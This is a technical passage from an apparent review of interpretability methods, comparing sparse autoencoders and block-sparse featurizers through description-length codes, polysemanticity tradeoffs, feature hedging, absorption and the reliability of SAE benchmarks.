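**Tolerated error.** With a looser tolerance, the researcher can round the coefficients more coarsely, so each active feature takes fewer bits to encode. This helps the dictionary with more active features. The comparison also depends on whether the tolerance applies to the squared error or to the network's own loss, since two dictionaries with the same squared error may raise that loss by different amounts.

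**The residual.** If Alice sends the residual, accuracy earns credit directly instead of merely having to pass a threshold. Suppose the residual follows a bell curve, spread evenly over 768 directions, and Alice rounds it finely. Cutting the unexplained variance from 7 to 6 per cent then saves

(768 / 2) × log₂ (7 / 6) ≈ 85 bits per token

That is more than the gap between the narrow and wide SAEs in any row of the indexing table. A small gain in accuracy can therefore outweigh a sizeable difference in sparsity, which fits Bricken and colleagues' experience that dense but accurate runs could have the lowest total.

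Pixels come in whole grey levels, and Ramírez and Sapiro round the residual to the same step. Activations have no such natural unit, but as long as the step is small compared with the residual, halving it adds 768 bits per token to every dictionary's total and does not change the ranking. A coarse step can change the ranking, because errors smaller than the step add almost no bits.

At 8 bits per number, the wide SAE's decoder takes about 6.1 billion bits and the narrow one's about 154 million. When Alice sends lists of names, the wide SAE uses 58 fewer bits per token, so it needs about 103 million tokens to make up the difference. If the decoder's precision grows with the data, at ½ log₂ n bits per number as in Ramírez and Sapiro's code, the wide SAE needs about 177 million tokens. Anyone who counts the decoder must therefore decide which tokens the dictionary is for, because the training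 set, a test set and all the text that the network will ever process contain very different numbers of tokens.

**Dependence between inputs.** Neighbouring inputs often share features. Ramírez and Sapiro let the probability of a feature depend on whether the patches to the north, west and north-west had used it. The SAE codes in the table above treat each token independently. Under such a code, a feature that is active on 2 per cent of tokens takes 0.141 bits per token. If the feature comes in runs of ten tokens on average and the code takes account of the previous token, it takes 0.030. A code of this kind would use far fewer bits for a feature that follows the topic of a passage than for an equally common feature that switches on and off frequently, and it would still treat each feature separately.

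### The case for coding features separately

Ayonrinde and colleagues derive separate coding from independent additivity, their requirement that people can understand each feature without the others. Someone who reads features one at a time cannot use one feature to predict another. The bits that separate coding uses above the joint entropy measure how much the features depend on each other, and penalising this dependence is useful to a researcher who wants separate features.

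The toy models count against this argument. In the co-occurring case, A and B are independently additive because their vectors add up. Someone could understand "salt" and "pepper" separately even if the two words nearly always appeared together. Separate coding nevertheless favours the dictionary with a feature for the combination, which is harder to read as a single concept. Additivity depends on what the features mean, while the total correlation depends on how often they occur together, so neither determines the other. Ayonrinde and colleagues also count the hierarchy as independently additive but code "bird" conditionally, so additive features do not have to be coded separately.

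Some evidence from trained SAEs supports the defence. *MetaSAEs* (2026) adds a training penalty meant to stop features from being mixtures of other features. On GPT-2 large, its features co-occurred less than those of an ordinary SAE with the same L0 of 64, after allowing for how common each feature was, and scored higher on an automated test of interpretability. Its reconstruction error was 9.3 per cent higher, so better reconstruction does not explain the better scores. Narrower features could also score higher, but *MetaSAEs* argues that the features had not just become narrower. Lower dependence and easier interpretation went together here, but the penalty targeted mixtures, and separate coding may reward mixtures when concepts are strongly correlated.

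Other evidence suggests that the link is not close. In *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, Clarke found that features occur together in clusters and sometimes work in combination, for instance to resolve an ambiguous word or phrase. Most of the features could still be interpreted independently. A separate code would use extra bits because of this dependence, even though it makes the features little harder to interpret. The clusters were also smaller and rarer in wider SAEs. If that means less total correlation, separate coding overstates the description length for narrow dictionaries more than for wide ones, and a researcher who uses it would tend to choose a wider dictionary than one who uses a joint code.

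So separate coding is a reasonable choice for someone who wants statistically independent features, but wanting understandable features is not enough to justify it.

### Comparisons on trained SAEs

No published study seems to have measured the same trained SAEs under several of these codes. *SAE Bench*, a public suite of eight evaluations, includes L0, automated interpretability, probing and unlearning, but not code length. *Structuring Sparsity* tests several levels of distortion on a vision model but keeps the rest of its coding scheme fixed.

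The list of names, the number for the whole set and the separate entropies would be easy to compute from a record of which features were active and how strongly. The joint entropy is much harder, since 25,000 on-off features have 2²⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations and no data set could be large enough to measure how common each one is. A researcher would have to assume a simpler pattern of dependence between features, such as a tree, and would get an upper bound that depends on that assumption.

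## Single directions or blocks of directions in a vision model

So far, each learned feature has been a single direction with a coefficient for its strength. Days of the week fit this form badly because they run in a cycle. *Structuring Sparsity*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses code length to test whether a feature should be a small group of directions instead.

### Features with several dimensions

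In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B places days, ages, temperatures and colours along smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. When they moved an activation along the curve from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed smoothly. An SAE can represent a circle with a few directions that span its plane and stay active all the way round, or with many directions that are each active on one arc. Bhalla and colleagues found that trained SAEs do some of both. An accurate SAE still preserves the circle, but the circle isn't visible in any single feature.

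A block-sparse featurizer (BSF) replaces each direction with a block of *b* directions that are either all active or all inactive. With *G* blocks, the reconstruction is

x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G

D_g contains the directions of block *g*, and z_g is a list of *b* coordinates that are all zero except in *k* blocks. The norm of z_g measures how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block distinguishes the feature's values, such as Tuesday and Friday. With *b* = 1, a BSF is an SAE whose coefficients can be negative.

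The team built three variants:

- The vanilla BSF learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the *k* blocks with the longest coordinate vectors.
- The Grassmannian BSF makes the directions within a block perpendicular unit vectors, and encodes with the same directions, multiplied by one learned scale.
- The Group Lasso BSF shortens every coordinate vector by a learned threshold and sets those below the threshold to zero. Training also penalises the vectors' lengths. The number of active blocks varies between inputs, so *k* is an average.

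All three select blocks by length because the directions inside a block are only a choice of axes. Rotating them changes the coordinates but not the length or the reconstruction.

The design follows from a statistical model in which each block is active with probability π and, if active, is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of *b* dimensions. If the activation is the sum of the active blocks plus noise of variance σ², the most probable coordinates minimise

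½ ‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² ln((1 − π) / π × volume of the ball)

For a large ball, the volume grows with *b*, so a block with more dimensions has to remove more error to be worth activating.

### Recovering known shapes

The team first tested the BSFs on artificial activations with 128 dimensions. They made 128 factors, half straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices, and added four factors together for each input. For each factor, they found the block whose activity best predicted the factor's presence, and measured how much of the variance in the factor's contribution that block recovered. The BSFs recovered between 0.93 and 0.97 on average, and a TopK SAE about 0.53, out of a possible 0.99. The team scored the SAE on as many of its best-fitting directions as the factor had dimensions, so having one-dimensional features does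 not by itself explain the SAE's lower score.

These data are sums of low-dimensional shapes, as BSFs assume, and the team reported each method at its best setting. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) ran a similar test on the Grassmannian variant at one fixed setting. They also grouped the SAE's directions after training by which ones tended to be active together.

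| Method | Variance recovered, independent factors | Variance recovered, correlated factors |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, ungrouped directions | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, better of two grouping methods | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Grassmannian BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

With independent factors, grouping the SAE's directions closed about 70 per cent of the gap, so much of its low score came from reading them one at a time. Jerpelea and Ananthram also found that BSFs often split a curved shape between two blocks, even with exactly as many blocks as factors. Sometimes a single block captured up to three separate lines.

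### A code with four parts

Real activations come without a list of true factors, and reconstruction error can't choose the block size because larger blocks always reconstruct better. The team therefore measured the length of a message with four parts:

L(x) = log₂ C(G, k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(D) / N

The first term, the support term, tells Bob which *k* of the *G* blocks are active. The others are for the coordinates, the residual *r* and the dictionary, which Alice sends once for *N* tokens. If δ is the error that Alice and Bob tolerate in each dimension,

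L(z) = Σ_g p_g Σ_j ½ log₂(1 + σ²_gj / δ)

L(r) = Σ_a ½ log₂(1 + λ_a / δ)

L(D) / N = G b (d − b) log₂ N / (2N)

p_g is how often block *g* is active, and σ²_gj is the variance of the block's coordinates along its *j*th main axis when it is active. λ_a is the variance of the residual along its *a*th main axis, and *d* is the number of dimensions in the activation. A dictionary of 8,192 three-dimensional blocks for 768-dimensional activations takes about 22 bits per token if *N* is 10 million and about 2.5 if *N* is 100 million.

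The code for the coordinates depends only on their variances, so a circle and a filled disc with the same variances get the same code length, even though a point on a circle needs only an angle. The total code length can therefore support the idea that features occupy small subspaces, but not that they form curves within them.

Grouping most affects the support term, which is the number of bits needed to identify the active blocks or directions. If 16 of 8,192 three-dimensional blocks are active, identifying them takes log₂ C(8192, 16) ≈ 164 bits. An SAE with the same 24,576 directions and 48 active coefficients needs log₂ C(24576, 48) ≈ 497 bits. *Learning with Structured Sparsity* (2009) described this saving for signals made up of whole groups. If the 48 directions an input needs are in 48 different blocks, the sender has to identify all 48 blocks, which takes about 421 bits, and send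 144 coordinates instead of 48.

Alice could make the same saving with an SAE by giving one name to directions that are always active together, but the 497-bit figure doesn't reflect this.

### Results on DINOv3

The team trained the BSFs on the last layer of DINOv3, a vision model that Meta released in 2025. DINOv3 divides an image into patches and computes 768 numbers for each. The team varied the block dimension (nine values from 1 to 32), the dictionary size (4,096 to 32,768 blocks), and the number of active blocks (8 to 64). They left out the largest combinations, which gave 96 configurations per variant, or 288 in all.

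To choose the tolerance, the team rounded the activations more and more coarsely and fed them to linear probes trained on the original activations. The probes still classified images and labelled their regions almost as well when the rounding error reached 20 per cent of the variance, but depth estimation kept 95 per cent of its accuracy only up to an error of about 10 per cent. The team calculated code lengths at tolerances of 1, 5, 10 and 20 per cent, and based its main result on the 20 per cent tolerance.

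With the Grassmannian variant, blocks gave shorter codes than single directions at every dictionary size and every number of active blocks. The shortest codes came from blocks of two to four dimensions, and smaller blocks did better in larger dictionaries. For the vanilla variant, the best dimension was 1, 2 or 3, depending on the setting. The Group Lasso variant tolerated the largest blocks but left a larger residual. Because the minima in code length were shallow and the grid was coarse, the team trusts the direction of the effect but not the exact number of dimensions.

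A best dimension of 1 means that single directions gave the shortest code, so it seems that blocks did not shorten the code for the vanilla variant at some settings. This does not fit the paper's statement that blocks gave shorter codes for all three variants. The team suggests that a free decoder can already spread a feature's structure across several directions.

Part of the difference between the variants may come from the scale of their coordinates. The vanilla BSF limits the total size of each block's directions, so four equally long directions in a block can each have a length of at most ½. To give the same reconstruction, their coordinates must be at least twice as large as in the Grassmannian variant, where each direction has length 1. At the same δ, this adds about one bit to each large coordinate.

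### What the comparison held fixed

The published comparison varies the block dimension but keeps *G* and *k* fixed. An SAE with 16 active directions therefore has the same support term as a BSF with 16 active blocks, and the 333-bit saving in the example above does not arise. The blocks gave shorter codes because their extra coordinates saved more bits on the residual than they added to the rest of the message.

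Suppose the activations have a variance of 1 per dimension, δ is 0.2, and the residual contains 40 per cent of the variance, spread evenly. An extra coordinate that captures a variance of 4 takes about 2.2 bits to send and shortens the code for the residual by about 4.8 bits. If the coordinate belongs to a block that is already active, Alice doesn't have to name it, so the total falls by about 2.6 bits. In the SAE with 48 active directions, naming one more takes about 9 bits, so sending the same coordinate would lengthen the total.

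A stricter test would give both methods the same number of directions and active coordinates. The grid includes such pairs, for example 16 active blocks out of 8,192 with four dimensions each, and 64 active directions out of 32,768. Their support terms are about 164 and 664 bits. The SAE can combine its directions more freely, but this would have to shorten the rest of its description by about 500 bits to make up the difference. A gap this large would reflect the code for the active set as much as it reflects DINOv3.

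The formula for the residual also favours accurate reconstructions. The usual formula for lossy coding assigns no bits to a dimension whose variance is at or below δ. The team used a smoother formula so that the best block dimension would vary less with the tolerance. It assigns 384 bits to a residual with variance δ in all 768 dimensions, although that error is already acceptable. A larger block can therefore shorten the message by removing error that Bob would have tolerated.

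### Evidence that does not depend on the code

The team also measured how many dimensions each block used, using stable rank, which is the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance along its main axis. On DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off near 3, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. The team concluded that visual features are typically two- to four-dimensional.

Effective rank, which is based on how evenly the variance is spread, was much higher than stable rank, at about 10 for the vanilla and Grassmannian variants at 16 dimensions. The two measures can easily differ. For example, a block with a variance of 8 along one axis and 1 along each of fifteen others has a stable rank of 2.9 and an effective rank of 11.2. Neither measure shows whether a block contains one three-dimensional feature or three unrelated lines, which Jerpelea and Ananthram saw in their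 artificial data.

The team looked for the single feature that best detected each class of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They scored features by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. Blocks scored higher than SAE features at every *k*, and their lead grew with *b*. But the team used the class labels to find the best direction within each block, while each SAE feature had only its own coefficient. More dimensions give more directions to choose from, so some lead would be likely even if the blocks were arbitrary groups.

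A test on rendered scenes avoided fitting to class labels. The team moved a simulated sun around twelve three-dimensional models and searched for blocks whose activity changed with the light. One block tracked brightness at every height of the sun, and another tracked the amount of shadow. This is good evidence that blocks can correspond to physical properties. It is weaker evidence that features need several dimensions, because one direction could also track brightness, which is a single number, and the team did not report how an SAE performed on these scenes.

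*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether editing features could make a robot model reach for a different object. For edits to the noun in the instruction, about 2 three-dimensional blocks reproduced 83.8 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole activation, and 3.5 SAE features reproduced 81.9 per cent. For edits to the image, 20 blocks reproduced 84.6 per cent and 36 SAE features reproduced 97.3 per cent. Both kinds of edit used fewer blocks than SAE features, but the SAE features used fewer coordinates in total. The typical dimension was also different here, as blocks of 16 dimensions had a mean stable rank of about 5.3.

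### Every design assumes a geometry

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every SAE design makes an assumption about how a network arranges its concepts, and finds the concepts that fit it. A standard SAE feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. In a TopK SAE, features compete to be active, and the regions where they are active can separate concepts that lie at different angles. But a TopK SAE uses the same number of features for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

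Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters, each standing for a concept. Standard SAEs reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 on one that it could not. On clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's dimension. They then designed SpaDE, an SAE whose features respond to an activation's distance from learned points. SpaDE isolated both kinds of cluster and adapted the number of active features to the cluster's dimension. On DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, its best features also detected ten object classes better than the other SAEs' best features did.

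SpaDE did well on data in which each input belongs to one concept, and BSFs did well on data in which each input is a sum of four concepts. The two papers share authors, and *Structuring Sparsity* criticises SpaDE for assigning each activation to one region instead of treating it as a sum. The tests show that each method works when its assumption holds, but not which assumption holds in DINOv3.

A fixed block size is another such assumption. When Jerpelea and Ananthram mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions, training put features into blocks of the wrong size. Subtracting an MDL-inspired penalty for each dimension did not help. The best assignment would have had a lower loss, but features that settled in a block early in training stayed there. Fel, Kowal and Byun write in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that block sparsity is unlikely to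 suit every kind of model.

### One curve feature or many

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has ten neurons in an early layer that respond to curves, each preferring a different orientation. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained an SAE on part of that layer. Some of its features matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations that no neuron covered. One feature responded to two very different orientations. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, that feature became weaker and two others, one for each orientation, became stronger, so the curve features depended partly on the training settings.

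The Goodfire team trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16-dimensional blocks on the same network and found one block that stayed active at every orientation. They conclude that the large number of SAE features is "an artifact of the featurizer—not a property of the network". They argue that an SAE has to limit how many coefficients are active, so it does better with one local direction for each range of orientations than with several directions that are always active.

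They also looked for structure inside the block. As a curve turns through a full circle, the block's contribution traces a closed loop, which they split into parts that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three parts accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. When they fed the block a signal that repeated only once per turn, plus noise, the second and third parts each fell to 0.04 per cent, so the extra repetitions come from the network.

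This test rules out noise, but not a network with many separate curve detectors, which would also produce extra repetitions. If each neuron had a bell-shaped response to orientation with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, the first three parts of their combined activity would account for 54, 30 and 12 per cent of the variance, regardless of the number of neurons.

The curve neurons are part of InceptionV1, which sets negative values to zero separately for each one, so the network itself divides the orientations between several units. The SAE's settings may still determine how many more curve features it finds and which orientations each covers.

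## When the shortest code mixes several concepts in one feature

A short code helps interpretability researchers only if its features stand for separate concepts. Tommaso Mencattini, Francesco Montagna and Francesco Locatello show in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that these aims can conflict. In a model where the underlying concepts are known, they find that the most efficient dictionary can mix several concepts in one feature. They measure rate by L0 alone and don't count the dictionary, so applying their result to codes measured in bits takes a further step.

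### A measure of mixing

In the model, each concept is either present (c = 1) or absent (c = 0), and the activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present:

x = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_n v_n

To measure how much a dictionary of *m* features mixes these concepts, Mencattini and colleagues compare each learned direction *d* with the concept whose direction is closest to it:

P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − max_ℓ cos²(dᵢ, v_ℓ))

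P is 0 if every learned direction lines up with a single concept. If concepts v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, the direction v₁ + v₂ has a squared cosine of ½ with each, so it adds ½ to the sum. Duplicates do not increase P, so ten features for the same concept would still give a P of 0.

They then define R*(D₀, P₀) as the lowest L0 of any dictionary with an error of at most D₀ and a polysemanticity of at most P₀. Their first theorem is that R* can't fall when either limit becomes stricter, because a stricter limit can rule out dictionaries but can't add any with a lower L0.

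This theorem needs no assumptions about the concepts or the SAE, but it is weak. It would still hold if P measured something irrelevant, such as the share of directions whose first coordinate is negative. It also allows for the possibility that requiring monosemantic features adds nothing to the code length.

To find out when the cost is positive, Mencattini and colleagues also assume that the concepts' directions are perpendicular unit vectors, that the SAE has no biases (the constants that an encoder and decoder normally add), and that each learned direction is an unweighted sum of concept directions. The squared error then equals the number of concepts that the reconstruction omits or wrongly includes.

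### Three concepts and two features

Suppose there are three concepts, but the dictionary has room for only two features, both of which can be active at once. One dictionary stores concepts 2 and 3. The other stores concept 3 and a joint feature, 1 + 2, which is active only when concepts 1 and 2 are both present. The joint dictionary has the lower expected error when

p₁₂ + p₁₂₃ > p₂ + p₂₃

where each *p* is the probability that exactly that set of concepts is present. On the left are the cases in which concepts 1 and 2 occur together, where the monosemantic dictionary omits concept 1. On the right are the cases in which concept 2 occurs without concept 1, where the joint feature stays off and the reconstruction omits concept 2.

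If the probabilities in the inequality are 0.30, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, in that order, the joint dictionary's expected error is 0.25 lower. The table also includes invented probabilities for the other sets, chosen so that no other pair of single concepts would do better than concepts 2 and 3.

| Concepts present | Probability | Error, features 2 and 3 | Error, features 1 + 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
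| none | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| L0 | | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The joint dictionary is more accurate and sparser. Its advantage in error would grow from 0.25 to 0.30 if only one feature could be active at a time.

For monosemantic dictionaries, Mencattini and colleagues prove an identity:

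rate + distortion = expected number of concepts present

Each active feature in a monosemantic dictionary accounts for one concept and removes one unit of error, so L0 plus error equals the average number of concepts. This holds when concepts are perpendicular, directions have no fractional weights, and features are active only when their concept is present. In the example, the sum is 0.90 + 0.40 = 1.30. The joint dictionary's total is only 0.95, because one active feature can account for two concepts. To match its error of 0.15, a monosemantic dictionary would need a third feature and an L0 of at least 1.15.

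Feature splitting can also reduce the error in this model. A dictionary could store 1 + 2 and a separate feature for "2 without 1", leaving out concept 3. This dictionary has a lower error than the monosemantic one when p₁₂ is larger than p₃ + p₁₃ + p₂₃, which is not true here. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' splitting model, by contrast, both dictionaries reconstructed every activation exactly.

Mencattini and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the concepts can't all be perpendicular. They varied the number of active features from one to eight and added a penalty on mixing, using seven random seeds. Less mixing required a higher L0 at a given error and left a larger error at a given L0. The direction follows from the theorem, because the curves show the best run within each limit. The sweep does show that these increases were not zero,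 even though the data broke one of the theorem's assumptions.

### Joint occurrence or correlation

The inequality for the joint feature is equivalent to P(1 | 2) > ½, so storing the two concepts together shortens the code when concept 1 is present in more than half of the cases where concept 2 is present.

The joint dictionary can have a smaller expected error than the monosemantic one even when the concepts are uncorrelated. If three independent concepts are each present in 60 per cent of inputs, the expected error is 0.48 with the joint dictionary and 0.60 with the monosemantic one. The monosemantic dictionary can also do better when the correlation is strong. If concepts 1 and 2 are each present in 5 per cent of inputs, and concept 1 is present in 40 per cent of the inputs with concept 2, their correlation is 0.37, but the joint dictionary has the larger error. Mencattini and colleagues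 therefore argue that joint occurrence causes mixing, and that earlier explanations based on correlation are at best approximate.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single feature on activations made from two perpendicular concepts. When the concepts were independent, the feature's direction matched concept 1 exactly. When concept 2 was more likely in the presence of concept 1, the direction also contained some of concept 2, unless the sparsity penalty was strong enough to prevent it. When concept 2 was less likely in the presence of concept 1, the direction contained a negative amount of concept 2. They call this mixing "hedging" and attribute it to the reconstruction error, because a feature that partly covers two concepts can leave less error than one that covers a single concept perfectly.

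The two accounts differ mainly because Chanin and colleagues' SAE had a bias and the model of Mencattini and colleagues does not. If a feature is active exactly when concept 1 is present, the direction that minimises the squared error is

with a bias: v₁ + [P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)] v₂

without a bias: v₁ + P(2 | 1) v₂

The bias is the same for every input, so it can cover concept 2 at the rate it occurs without concept 1. For independent concepts the bracket is then zero, leaving nothing for the feature to cover. In Chanin and colleagues' independent case, the bias learned concept 2 with a weight of 0.2, the concept's probability. Without a bias, any joint occurrence pulls the feature towards concept 2. The three-concept model has a threshold of ½ because it doesn't allow fractional weights, so any weight below ½ rounds to zero. Ordinary SAEs have biases and fractional weights, so correlation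 is probably a better guide than this threshold to which concepts they will mix.

### Too few features, or too few active

In Chanin and colleagues' experiment, a full-width SAE, with one feature per concept, recovered both concepts even when they were correlated. Nobody knows the full width for a language model, so the researchers measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 features to a trained SAE, then continued training both the enlarged SAE and the original. If an old feature had been mixing in concepts that now had their own features, its direction should lose the components that point along those new features.

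On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, the old features changed in this way more than expected by chance at every dictionary width from 128 to 65,536, though the effect was much smaller in wide dictionaries. For example, one new feature responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most in the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an attribute in those links.

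A dictionary with as many features as there are concepts can still mix concepts if too few features are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated activations from 50 correlated concepts with perpendicular directions, of which 11 were present on average, and trained SAEs with 50 features. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the concepts exactly. With an L0 of 18, it learned many of them but mixed others, and with an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture.

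They then built an SAE from the true directions and also limited its L0 to 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, so a researcher who compared the two at equal sparsity would reject the correct dictionary. Raising the L0 later in training does not fully correct the features. SAEs that began with an L0 of 2 and ended with 11 still had many wrong features, while those that began with 20 and ended with 11 learned the right ones.

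Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, if the L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. The proof applies to SAEs without biases and requires only that concepts occur together. Their experiments used SAEs with biases, and uncorrelated concepts did not mix, as the formulas above predict.

One way to estimate the right L0 for a real network is to find the L0 at which the learned directions overlap least, since directions that share a concept also overlap. On artificial data, this method found the true L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, it suggests an L0 of about 200 to 250, while most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The estimate is uncertain because the minimum is often shallow, but it agrees with the L0 at which probes using 16 features did best. However, an earlier study that tested how well single features detected a word's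 first letter found the cleanest features in SAEs with an L0 of only 25 to 50, in the first half of the same model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested five SAE designs on a larger artificial data set. It has 768 dimensions and 16,384 known concepts, some correlated and others arranged in hierarchies, with an average of 34 present at a time. They gave each SAE 4,096 features, fewer than the number of concepts, because they think SAEs for language models are always too narrow.

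The Matryoshka SAE recovered concepts best. It trains nested dictionaries, so the first few features must reconstruct the activation without the rest. Its features detected their concepts with an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised probes, but it reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time to cover what the earlier ones left unexplained, had the lowest reconstruction error but recovered the concepts badly. When the researchers packed the same concepts into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed better and recovered the concepts worse. At equal width and L0, a code based on L0 × (B + log₂ D) has the same length for both designs, so the choice would depend on reconstruction error and favour the Matching Pursuit SAE, even though its features match the concepts less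 well.

### Testing the metrics on language models

In a language model the true concepts are unknown, so nobody can calculate P. Researchers use other scores for interpretability. Mencattini and colleagues used their theorem to audit nine of these scores, all from SAEBench, on SAEs trained on Gemma's activations. They compared pairs in which one SAE had a lower L0 or a lower error than the other, and was not higher on either measure. By their reasoning, the SAE with the stricter limits should be more polysemantic. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each score ranked the two SAEs the other way. A random score would give 50 per cent.

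| Metric | TopK SAEs (%) | ReLU SAEs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 89 | 99 |
| Unlearning | 76 | 79 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 61 | 86 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 53 | 86 |
| Absorption | 48 | 77 |
| Feature splitting | 44 | 41 |
| Sparse probing | 35 | 71 |

Automated interpretability scores a feature by having one language model describe it and another use the description to predict where it is active. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that this resource-intensive score is the least faithful of all.

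That conclusion holds only if the theory carries over to real SAEs. Even if it does, the theorem concerns the best dictionary that meets each pair of limits, while the audit compares individual trained SAEs, which may not be the best. At a fixed width, allowing more active features normally lowers the error, so an SAE with both lower L0 and lower error probably differs in some other way, such as being wider or better trained. Wider SAEs also hedge less. The SAEs with lower L0 and error may therefore have been more interpretable, as the automated score suggested.

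*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), a separate audit, avoids this assumption. Chanin evaluated the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The automated interpretability score varied by only about 0.5 per cent, so its disagreement with the theory is unlikely to be noise. He could not check the score against known concepts, because computing it requires real text.

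Two other metrics did badly in Chanin's tests. Spurious correlation removal measures how far deleting features removes a probe's bias, and targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting the features for one class harms only that class's probe. When he deleted the top 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, as if untrained SAEs were better. The most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing, which predicts labels from a few features, with 113 data sets instead of the usual five. Sparse probing also had the fewest reversals among the TopK SAEs in the audit by Mencattini and colleagues. Even so, Chanin found that the metrics ranked similar SAEs almost independently of one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.08.

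### Whether code length is to blame

A defender of MDL could blame these failures on dictionaries that are too narrow or too sparse, or on using L0 instead of bits, rather than on code length itself.

In the three-concept example, the joint dictionary still gives the shorter code when we count bits. With a separate code for each feature, it takes 1.93 bits per input and the monosemantic dictionary takes 1.99. With a single code for both features together, they take 1.77 and 1.86 bits. Each dictionary has two directions, so including the decoder adds the same number of bits to both.

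The reply about width is stronger. With a third feature, a monosemantic dictionary can reconstruct every activation in the example exactly, which neither two-feature dictionary can do. With a tolerance of zero, Ayonrinde and colleagues' procedure would therefore reject both two-feature dictionaries. With a tolerance of 0.15, it would select the joint dictionary, because the three-feature one takes more bits (2.96 under separate coding).

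The same is true of the 50 concepts in *Sparse but Wrong*. With a strict tolerance, an L0 of 5 would leave too much error and an L0 of 18 would waste bits, so the shortest code should belong to the correct dictionary. With a tolerance of 2.73, the mixed SAE with an L0 of 5 would qualify, while the true directions would need more active features to qualify. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that MDL cannot choose the L0 at a given width, because it requires nearly equal reconstruction and changing the L0 changes the error. In practice, the researcher makes the choice by setting the tolerance. Real SAEs leave a good deal of error, and nobody knows which tolerance would exclude mixtures.

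Absorption happens even when an SAE has enough features and no reconstruction error. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four features on four perpendicular concepts. It recovered all four when the concepts occurred independently. The researchers then changed the data so that concept 1 occurred only with concept 0, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The feature for concept 0 stopped activating whenever concept 1 was present, and the feature for concept 1 took on the sum of the two concepts' directions, v₀ + v₁. The SAE could then represent both concepts with one active feature instead of two, without adding error.

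The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2-2b. One SAE feature detected words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction contained a small component of "starts with S", and removing that component nearly eliminated the feature's effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Every SAE tested showed some absorption, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, so raising the L0 may reduce it.

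Using bits instead of L0 does not favour the true concepts here either. In the four-concept experiment, concept 0 was present in 25 per cent of inputs and concept 1 in 5 per cent. With separate coding, the features for these concepts take 1.10 bits if they match the true concepts and 1.01 bits if one has absorbed the other. With joint coding, the two dictionaries take the same number of bits, as they did for animals and birds.

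No dictionary width avoids both hedging and absorption, because widening a dictionary to reduce hedging tends to increase absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but Chanin and colleagues found that the small inner dictionaries in these SAEs hedge more, as other narrow dictionaries do. They improved the scores for sparse probing and feature splitting by giving each inner dictionary about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one. They chose that ratio by comparing benchmark scores, and expect that no single ratio will suit every feature.

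## Which features survive when the dictionary grows

Widening a dictionary replaces features as well as adding them. For example, Bricken and colleagues found three base64 features at width 4,096 that had replaced a single broader one. Of the three, one was active mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Features also merged from one width to the next, so the dictionaries did not form a tree. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries represent the same features less specifically. If they are right, the exact width matters less than it seems, because a narrow dictionary is a rough summary of a wide one.

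### New features and recombined features

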